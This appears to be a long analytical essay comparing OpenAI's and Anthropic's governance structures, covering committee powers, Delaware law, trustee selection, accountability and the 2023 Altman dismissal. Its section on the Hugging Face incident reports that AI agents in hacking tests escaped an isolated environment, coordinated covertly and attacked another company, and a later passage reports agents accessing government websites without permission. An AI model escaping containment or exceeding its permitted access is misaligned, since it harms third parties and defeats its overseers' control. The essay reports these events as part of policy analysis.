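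This shows that the committee does more than receive reports. But the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back, perhaps because OpenAI's management respects the committee, or perhaps because the committee has asked only for delays that management could easily accept. Trying to stop a release that Altman strongly wanted would be a harder test of its authority.

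### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code.

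OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene, according to Not For Private Gain and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What staff had found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| June 27 | Responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests | They advised that stopping the tests "was not required" |
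| July 4–7 | Agents had crashed an internal server | Staff closed a known security hole and resumed the tests |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

The SSC's clearest power would not have helped, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee also oversees safety practices during development and can require "mitigation measures", which could arguably include stopping a test, but it would have had to know about the problem. If the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board, OpenAI's board and Kolter probably did not either.

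The public record shows a role for the committee only after the attack. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that the SSC was overseeing its review and receiving regular briefings on new security controls. A week later, it promised to go over the completed review with the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. In August, OpenAI announced clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run, but it did not say in its summary whether the SSC had a part in them.

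Not For Private Gain treats the incident as a sign that OpenAI may be breaking the mission-only rule. The evidence for that is weak, because staff made the known decisions while the rule applies to directors, and carelessness can produce the same mistakes as a desire for profit. The campaign raises a stronger point when it asks whether the SSC had heard about the earlier failures. If not, the SSC lacked the information to do its job; otherwise, it needs to explain why the tests continued.

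*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the incident probably falls below the reporting thresholds in state AI laws, leaving the public dependent on what OpenAI chooses to disclose. Senator Josh Hawley gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions and said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). California's attorney general has also opened an investigation, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published in November 2026.

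### The pauses that followed

OpenAI then slowed its work several times. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* urged caution because of the incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. The company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. It restarted its largest run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level.

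In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. On September 28, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behaviour.

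*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the September delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, and does not mention the SSC. The committee may have pressed for the delay in private, or management may have acted before the committee needed to. Kolter testified months earlier, so this was not one of the two formal delays he described. The episode shows that OpenAI can hold back an important product, but it is weak evidence that the SSC can make it do so.

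### Who does the committee's work?

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The SSC therefore depends heavily on the people it oversees, as Anthropic's outside directors do.

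The California Attorney General's memorandum requires OpenAI Group to provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the SSC lacks analysts, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation has not insisted on them, although most of its directors also sit on the board of the company that would have to supply them. Staff borrowed from OpenAI would also have a conflict of interest, because they might later return to the teams they had been checking.

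Not For Private Gain points out that the Foundation's warrant, which pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises sharply, could also make the SSC reluctant to delay a valuable model.

Critics also doubt that OpenAI's internal safety process gives the committee reliable material. OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the document still described the company's old structure. It also lacked detailed safeguards for Critical models, although OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, shortly before the company disclosed the incident. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

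In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain calls a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. For example, the new document applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases, and it says only that the company "may" seek outside input, whereas the older one provides for outside testing. OpenAI (2026) replies that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the new document explains how it meets legal requirements. These two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI may keep following the stricter policy even though California can penalize it only for breaking the narrower one.

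OpenAI has since changed several things that critics complained about:

- In August, it began rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).
- In September, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board.
- OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argued that developers should document why a major training run is safe before continuing it.
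- In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.
- Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

The written safety arguments and outside assessments could help the SSC most, because it could check executives' accounts against them. To do that, it would need to receive the documents directly and have people to read them.

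OpenAI Group must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, and the first was due around late October 2026. Not For Private Gain had found none by September, and OpenAI appears not to have published one since. The campaign wants the report to disclose when the SSC has intervened, what staff the SSC has and how OpenAI defines a safety and security decision. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to disclose any of this.

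### What Anthropic's Trust can do

Anthropic describes the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but its prospectus gives the trustees no authority over daily management. They act indirectly, by electing directors and by advising the board and the company's leaders on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce its risks.

The Trust also has a right to information. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's original certificate gave the Trust advance notice of certain key company actions. With notice, trustees can object before a decision takes effect or ask their directors to look into it, but the company can still go ahead.

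The Trust has also had a role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safeguards the company's models need as they become more capable. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Trust. If those two executives decided to go ahead with a model after assessing its risks, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust before proceeding. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the procedure may have changed.

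That version gave the trustees some of the same information as Kolter, and perhaps more direct access to test results, since his rights depend on what the company's board receives. But changes to the policy required only consultation with the trustees, not their approval, so the board could pass a change they thought was reckless. The trustees could replace some of the directors afterward, but that might be too late to affect an imminent release.

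The board's safety and risk committee, whose two members both hold Trust seats, is closer to the decisions. If the board has given the committee power to halt a release, the two members can do so together. Otherwise, they need two more directors to vote with them at a full board meeting. The board can change or abolish a committee it created, whereas OpenAI Group's board has no such power over the SSC.

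Anthropic's approach has the advantage that its board decides on safety with the rest of the business in view, and four directors who agree can do much more than block a release. They can, for example, dismiss the chief executive. The SSC's power is more useful in a dispute over one release, because the SSC can act on a single model without winning a vote on the company's board. The Trust's power is better suited to a longer disagreement about how Anthropic's leaders run the company.

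### Can a company bind its board by contract?

The SSC's approval right rests on a contract, and Delaware's courts and legislature have recently disagreed about whether a contract can let someone else veto a board's decisions. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge of a company unless the corporate code or the certificate provides otherwise. It does not mention contracts, so such an agreement may be invalid.

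The leading case concerns Moelis & Company, an investment bank. When it went public in 2014, it signed an agreement requiring its founder, Ken Moelis, to approve 18 kinds of action in advance. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023, and Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled against the approval rights in February 2024. The judge asked two questions:

1. Does the contract govern how the company makes decisions, or is it an ordinary commercial deal, such as a loan that limits further borrowing?
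2. If it governs decisions, does it substantially prevent directors from using their own judgment about running the company?

The founder's approval rights were so broad that the board could do little of importance without him. The judge noted that the company could have given him much the same powers through its certificate.

Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature responded within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 1, 2024, lets a company promise its current or future stockholders that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with the consent of a named person or body. The board must decide what the company should receive in return. The contract cannot contradict the certificate or include anything that would be illegal in one.

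The new law did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued. In January 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the pension fund had sued too late. The court held that the approval rights were at most voidable, meaning they stood unless someone challenged them in time. It did not decide whether they had violated section 141(a).

Section 122(18) gives OpenAI's arrangement a firm basis because the Foundation is a stockholder and the company can agree to obtain the SSC's consent. Even under the 2024 ruling, a right limited to safety would have been easier to defend than a founder's veto over most of a bank's business. The statute does not remove directors' fiduciary duties, so a shareholder could still argue that directors breached them by signing or following such a contract. On safety issues, however, the mission-only rule would make it hard to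 complain that the directors had sacrificed profit.

The SSC's rights are set by contract, which is easier to change than a certificate of incorporation. OpenAI Group and the Foundation, whose boards overlap, could agree to weaken them. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need permission. If OpenAI put the approval right in its certificate, as it did with the mission-only rule, a change would also need a shareholder vote, and anyone could read the terms.

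The same law would let Anthropic give its Trust a veto over releases, because the Trust's Class T share makes it a stockholder. Anthropic has not announced any such plan. The trustees would need their own technical staff to use a veto well.

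## Who chooses the trustees and foundation directors, and who can hold them to account

Anthropic's trustees elect new trustees, and the OpenAI Foundation's board fills its own seats, so shareholders elect neither group. Many American charities work this way, and Morley and colleagues compare the Trust to the board of a nonprofit hospital. A hospital's trustees, however, do not usually control a company with investors who might want to overrule them.

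### How Anthropic's trustees get their seats

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search in which the company's founders had a part. Kevin Frazier, a Texas law professor, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. It could do both, because trustees who share the founders' worries about AI may also be quick to believe them when they say a risk is under control.

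The trustees have elected their own successors since then. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and consider their views, but the trustees make the final choice. Consultation might reveal a conflict of interest that the trustees had missed. It also lets Amodei object to candidates who, as trustees, would help choose the directors who can dismiss him. If the trustees dropped a candidate during consultation, the public would probably never know.

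Trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues reassess them often. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does no work, but they also make dissent risky. Suppose one of five trustees wants to replace a director over a safety dispute and the other four disagree. The four can wait for their colleague's term to end and elect someone else, without accusing the colleague of anything.

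Nine people have served as trustees with a vote. (A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to keep the Trust under Delaware law.)

| Trustee | Background | Service |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Global health | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety research | 2023 to April 2024 |
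| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zachary Robinson | Head of effective altruism organizations | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | National security | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since mid-2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | Since October 2026 |

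By this count, the Trust has not had five members since 2023. It had three in September 2026, when Anthropic was rewriting its charter for the public offering. If a majority of serving trustees can act, two of them could have chosen four of the company's seven directors. If the Trust needs a majority of all five seats, all three would have had to agree. Stubbs's arrival brought the number of trustees to four, which allows a tie.

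### Independence and expertise

Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors. They own no Anthropic stock, take no share of its profits and receive pay only for their service. They therefore have no direct financial reason to want a higher share price.

A trustee may still want a job at the company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust after about seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees who can move straight into management have a reason to stay on good terms with it, though there is no sign that this affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee, and his experience in government and law would have made him an obvious candidate anyway. American law addresses a similar problem in auditing by barring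 an accounting firm from auditing a company whose finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. Anthropic's public descriptions of the trustees' independence mention no such waiting period.

The Trust's expertise has also changed. The first trustees included Christiano, who had founded an organization for research on aligning AI with human interests. The four trustees in late October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Anthropic's prospectus still lists AI safety first among the fields of expertise it intends the Trust to have.

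When Cuéllar joined, Shah defended the broader membership in Anthropic's announcement (2026), arguing that AI was becoming a decisive factor in competition between countries and that the Trust needed people who understood this. The new trustees also have other relevant experience. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Stubbs has run large scientific projects and should be able to follow arguments about test results.

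This is a reasonable defence if the trustees' main job is to find capable directors. It is less convincing for the rare decisions about extreme risks that Anthropic gave as its reason for creating the Trust. Trustees can request information and resources from the company, so they could ask for technical advisers, but they would still have to recognize when they needed them. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust is an AI safety body, and his point about its present membership is fair, though an appointment to the vacant seat could partly answer it.

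### How OpenAI Foundation directors get their seats

The OpenAI Foundation had eight directors when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* quotes OpenAI's list, which describes all of them except Sam Altman as independent. Seven of them, all but Zico Kolter, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and Christiano joined only the Foundation's in September. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards.

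The overlap comes from OpenAI's earlier structure, in which the nonprofit's board governed the business directly. When the business got its own board, OpenAI put nearly all the same people on it. Directors who sit on both boards learn about the company's plans and problems firsthand, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to ask for information or wait for it. The shared directors can also act quickly, since they don't have to persuade a second group that something has gone wrong.

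The drawback is that the same people have two sets of duties. Suppose OpenAI is considering a profitable contract that would do some harm to its mission but raises no safety or security issue. As company directors, they may approve it after balancing profit against the public interest. As Foundation directors, they owe loyalty to the mission and the public, so they should ask whether they themselves ought to keep their seats on the company's board after approving the contract.

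Not For Private Gain argues that the power to appoint and dismiss the company's directors would be "effectively meaningless" if people on both boards put the company first. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the 2025 settlement gave the Foundation more protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

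### The attorneys general's conditions

The attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted most of the overlap but set two conditions on it. At least one Foundation director besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee had to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each.

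Christiano has no vote on the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet the first condition about a month before the deadline. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement mentions OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general but does not specify this commitment. Earlier in September, Not For Private Gain had complained that OpenAI had not yet appointed anyone to such a seat.

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests advanced models. Because he will help oversee OpenAI for the Foundation, he will stay out of all the center's model evaluations and all its matters involving OpenAI.

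Two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't sit on the company's board. Both are on the SSC, where they may have real influence. But if the Foundation's full board had to decide whether to replace one of the company's directors, the other nine, who sit on both boards, could easily outvote them.

The second condition is weaker because OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer delivers the training together with outside lawyers, so an officer of the company helps teach directors when to put the Foundation ahead of the company. Not For Private Gain presumes that OpenAI is complying, though nobody has publicly confirmed this. The campaign also wants to know whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. In a dispute between the two organizations, separate legal advice would probably help that board more than yearly training.

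### Directors who are also customers

OpenAI Group's own board decides which directors count toward the independent majority that the attorneys general require, based on whether their outside relationships or interests might compromise their judgment.

*Not For Private Gain* concedes that OpenAI passes a narrow version of the test, because Altman is the only director in management. But it argues that most directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests in the AI sector that could affect their judgment. Its newest examples are Vélez and Vince, who each run a company that uses OpenAI's products and appears in a customer profile on OpenAI's website.

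The effect of these ties is harder to establish than their existence. A customer wants low prices and products that work, not necessarily high returns for OpenAI's shareholders. An unsafe model might also badly harm a large bank. But a company that has built its operations around OpenAI's products has reason to dislike delays, and its chief executive may not want to quarrel with a major supplier.

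Stock exchanges usually allow ties of this kind. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director who runs one of the listed company's customers generally fails the independence test if that customer's payments exceed 5% of the listed company's revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the threshold would be $1 billion, more than almost any customer pays. The attorneys general's wording sounds stricter, but it sets no numerical limit, and the board applies it to its own members. OpenAI could settle part of the argument by publishing the standard its board uses and naming the directors who meet it.

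### Who can act if the trustees or Foundation directors fail

| Who might act | Against Anthropic's trustees | Against the OpenAI Foundation's directors |
|---|---|---|
| An attorney general | Probably not | Yes, for breach of duty or of the 2025 agreements |
| The company | Yes, if the trustees break the Trust's terms | No known right |
| The company's shareholders | Yes, if they own enough stock and have held it long enough | No known right |
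| Donors | Not applicable | Only in limited circumstances |
| Members of the public | No | No |

The attorneys general have the broadest powers. They can sue if the Foundation's directors put investors ahead of the mission, for example by letting the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must also be available to meet them twice a year, and senior executives of the company at least quarterly. These meetings give the attorneys general a chance to hear about a problem before they need to sue.

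But nobody can make either attorney general act. Both are elected officials with many other responsibilities, and OpenAI can afford a long court case. Their discussions with OpenAI are private, so the public cannot tell whether they ask difficult questions.

Anthropic's Trust probably has no comparable public supervisor. Attorneys general oversee charities, but the Trust's purpose includes fairly balancing its other aims against investors' financial interests, which is hard to describe as charitable. The Trust's original terms instead gave enforcement rights to the company and groups of its stockholders.

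The company would find it awkward to use its right to sue the trustees, because its board would normally make that decision and the trustees elect most of the board. Stockholders are more likely to bring a case. The seven founders own roughly 10% of the company's stock and have held shares since its early years. Amazon and Google might also qualify to sue, because the 2023 terms referred to a share of the company's equity, and non-voting stock is equity. People who bought their first shares in the November offering would probably have to wait before suing.

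A stockholder would have to show that the trustees had broken the Trust's terms. The case would be strong if a trustee had secretly taken Anthropic stock, but weak if the trustees had elected a director who turned out to be mediocre, because the terms leave that choice to them.

The people who can hold the trustees to account also have the wrong incentives. Stockholders have a motive to sue if trustees delay a profitable model for no good reason, because the delay loses them money. They have less reason to sue if overly deferential trustees let the company gamble recklessly with public safety, since they may well profit from it. The founders might still object because they wrote the mission, but they would most likely be the ones who chose to take the gamble.

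### What shareholders can do about the companies' directors

Shareholders can also sue the directors the Trust or the Foundation appoints over how they balance profit against the public benefit. Section 367 of Delaware's corporate code requires the shareholders who sue to own at least 2% of the company's shares or, at a listed company, $2 million in stock if that is less.

Anthropic's public offering therefore made such a suit much easier to bring. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, when a 2% stake would have been worth about $19 billion. Now a group with $2 million in stock can sue, so a pension fund or a wealthy campaigner could buy enough shares to bring a case on the public's behalf. The Trust would have to dismiss the directors instead of suing with its own holding, because its single Class T share is far less than 2% of the company and has no economic value.

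OpenAI Group is still private, so the 2% minimum applies. When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation's 26% was worth about $130 billion, so 2% was worth about $10 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft both easily qualify, but if the Foundation sued, its directors would mostly be suing themselves. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, which would reduce the minimum to $2 million.

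Even when plaintiffs meet the ownership minimum, most complaints would fail because the law protects informed, unconflicted directors. Complaints would be stronger against directors who had a personal stake in the decision or never considered the public benefit.

### Musk v. Altman and the limits of donors' rights

Donors usually cannot sue a charity merely because they dislike a change in its direction. They generally need to show that they gave the money on particular terms or kept some right over it. Otherwise, the job of supervising charities would pass from the attorney general to any donor who could afford a lawyer.

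Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, more than a quarter of all the donations it received as a nonprofit. In *Musk v. Altman*, he argued that OpenAI's leaders had accepted the money for a charitable purpose and then used it to build a business for private gain. Unlike most donors' cases, his reached a jury, which found in May 2026 that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding.

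The case was decided on timing, so the result does not establish that OpenAI kept its promises to donors. It does show that a donor's lawsuit offers the public little protection. A donor has to notice the problem, decide it is serious and sue before the time limit expires, while the charity's leaders may be giving reassurances. Attorneys general have more time. California's attorney general, for example, has ten years to bring many cases over charitable assets.

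Musk was also an unusual donor because he could pay for years of litigation and owned a competing AI company, which gave him a commercial reason to sue as well as a charitable one. A smaller donor without a commercial motive would probably have given up. Still, the trial gave the public sworn testimony from Kolter and Bret Taylor about how the Foundation oversees the company, which no regulator had done.

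### Which documents the public can read

Both companies depend on contracts that define each party's powers. Anthropic kept its most important one private until it needed to sell shares to the public.

| Document | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's certificate of incorporation | Yes |
| The Trust's governing agreement | Yes, since the October 2026 filing |
| The co-founders' agreement on their Class F share | Yes, since the October 2026 filing |
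| Anthropic's Voting Agreement, which may limit the Trust's choices | Not listed under that name in the filing |
| The contract on trustees' access to Anthropic's information and resources | Not listed separately in the filing |
| OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation | Yes |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general | Yes |
| The 2024 resolution on the SSC's powers | No |
| The contract giving the SSC its approval right | No |
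| The agreement on staff and resources for the Foundation | No |

The secrecy caused confusion about the Trust. Four days before Anthropic's filing, the *Wall Street Journal* article that Bilanz published in German said the Trust could block important decisions. Under the rights known at the time, the Trust received advance notice of certain actions, but only its directors could vote to stop them. Readers could not tell whether the newspaper meant those directors' votes or knew of a right that was not yet public.

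Even the public documents have often reached people through volunteers. Willison (2026) found Anthropic's certificates in an online folder that Zach Stein-Perlman had shared. The company's stated purpose changed from the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" in the 2021 version to humanity's long-term benefit in later ones. The change may be harmless, but the trustees take their own purpose from the company's, so it could alter what they are supposed to protect.

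As a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation must file a public return each year with the federal tax authority. The return covers matters such as directors' pay and the charity's grants, but it would not normally explain why the Foundation kept or replaced a director of OpenAI Group. loops notes that the Trust has no duty to file anything publicly. Anthropic must file publicly now that its shares trade on Nasdaq, and it must promptly report when a director joins or leaves.

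Anthropic has better rules for the body that appoints its directors, while OpenAI has better outside supervision. Neither regularly publishes how the trustees or foundation directors vote, or why. A stock market listing would probably force OpenAI to publish more of its contracts, as it did with Anthropic.

### Independence from shareholders, and its price

Anthropic made the best argument for insulating trustees when it announced the Trust in 2023. Stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock, all of which pushes directors toward shareholders' financial interests. If stockholders could easily dismiss the trustees, the trustees would face the same pressure, and there would be little point in having the Trust. Trustees may have to back directors who delay a product worth billions of dollars because of a danger that investors consider remote.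 They are more likely to do so if investors cannot punish them.

Critics can still object that the trustees' freedom from investors does not make them answerable to anyone else. Frazier called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The trustees repeat that gamble whenever they fill a seat, and small errors could accumulate. Trustees who find management reasonable will tend to elect others who agree, even if everyone acts in good faith. An ordinary board can drift in the same way, but shareholders can eventually vote it out.

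Officials at the Federal Reserve, Bernanke's former employer, have more job security than Anthropic's trustees but have to explain themselves far more often. The Fed's governors serve terms of up to 14 years, partly so that they can raise interest rates when politicians don't want them to. But the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The Fed publishes minutes of its meetings on interest rates, and its chair testifies to Congress.

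Anthropic could copy some of that without giving investors any more power. The Trust could publish its reasons for electing or removing a director and explain long vacancies. It could also make former trustees wait before joining management. Longer terms would protect dissenters but make a poor trustee harder to replace. Publishing reasons may lead trustees to speak less frankly about candidates if they expect to defend every choice in public.

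OpenAI has a different problem. Its Foundation has public officials to watch it, but most of its directors also help run the company it is supposed to control. More separate directors would help, at the price of a board that knows less about the business. (Research on older foundation-controlled companies, which a later section covers, bears on how much separation is desirable.)

Inaction would be the hardest failure to correct at either company, because if trustees or Foundation directors keep reappointing people who defer to management, a court may have no single decision to examine. California's attorney general could at least raise the matter at the next meeting with the Foundation. At Anthropic, the other trustees would be best placed to object, but they would have made the same appointments.

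## The dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 and the limits of formal control

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. No other mission-controlled board at a leading AI company has used its full power against management. No court overturned the decision and shareholders had no vote on it, but four days later the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of the directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

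### Six directors and four votes

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that every director except Altman and Brockman signed the dismissal on November 16. The nonprofit's 2016 bylaws, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), gave each director one vote and let a majority of those present dismiss an officer without cause. With all six directors voting, all four signatories were needed, because a three-three tie would have left Altman in his job. Sutskever later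 testified that he had thought a dismissal impossible until several directors left and Altman no longer had a clearly friendly majority.

If those bylaws still applied in 2023, they also allowed directors to act without warning Altman. A special board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice, and a board decision without a meeting required every director's consent. But the directors were also the nonprofit's only "members", with the power to elect and remove directors, and a majority of members could act in writing without notice. Four of them could remove Altman and Brockman from the board and then, as the only remaining directors, unanimously dismiss Altman as CEO without a meeting.

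Investors had no say because their stakes were in a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. Even Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion, had no seat on the board. *Not for Private Gain* quotes OpenAI's 2019 statement that all investors and employees signed agreements putting its charter (a statement of principles) first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Employees had accepted that the mission might cost them money, but they had not promised to keep working at OpenAI.

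### November 17 to 21

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when he joined a video call on Friday, November 17. Sutskever told him he was fired and that an announcement would follow shortly. Altman asked how he could help, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells the episode from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. In the announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it. It also named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as a director.

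Over the weekend, executives and hundreds of employees publicly backed Altman, and the directors discussed his return with him. Murati also tried to bring him back. On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered to hire everyone at OpenAI to work under Altman. Employees threatened to accept in a letter to the board. More than 700 of about 770 signed it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), and Field puts the eventual number above 750. Murati signed first, and by Monday morning Sutskever had signed too, although he had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier.

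After Sutskever changed his mind, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had a majority, with three of the four votes left once Altman and Brockman were gone. They could have kept Altman out, but on November 21 they agreed to let him return. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever lost their seats.

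### What the directors could not control

OpenAI's employees, who had had few chances to turn their shares into cash, were about to sell some of them to investors led by Thrive Capital. The sale eventually closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the earlier valuation could expect roughly $2.8 million. (The chapter gives the increase as nearly 300%, but its figures work out to about 176%.) During the crisis, investors were pulling out of such purchases and considering valuing the shares at zero.

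Microsoft's job offer made the threat to resign believable. An employee who quits in protest normally risks losing a salary while everyone else stays. The offer removed most of that risk, and the letter showed employees how many colleagues were ready to leave. The more people signed, the less reason the others had to stay, since a company without most of its researchers would be a poor place to work and its shares would be worth little.

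OpenAI also trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers. Altman had said earlier in 2023 that losing access to them would effectively paralyze the company's work. Microsoft does not appear to have threatened to cut off access, and it had reason to be careful because its share price had fallen on news of the dismissal. But Nadella wanted Altman back, and any new chief executive would have needed Nadella's cooperation from the first day.

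The board weakened its position by saying so little. Employees could not judge whether Altman had done something serious, and Field writes that the vague announcement set off conspiracy theories online. Altman testified in 2026 that even he had heard only that he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz (2026)).

Murati could have explained much of the board's decision, because she had given Sutskever many of the screenshots in a 52-page memo that he sent to the three outside directors. Toner testified that Murati's information had been a significant factor in the decision but that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team so. Murati would not remain interim chief executive unless the board found a way to "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position could help decide the outcome.

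Murati defended her choice at a conference in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Her text messages from that weekend show why she thought so. She told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from artificial general intelligence.

Some employees who signed the letter also had reasons unrelated to money. According to a trial report reposted by SarkariForms, former employee Rosie Campbell told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. She cannot speak for all 700 signatories, but her testimony shows that someone who cared about OpenAI's mission could conclude that the mission-driven board had to give way.

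### Why the board did it

The directors' accounts have been fairly consistent. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

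Sutskever's memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Sutskever had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She said her own complaints were entirely about management.

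Altman rejects this account. He testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal". The jury did not have to decide whose account was right, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

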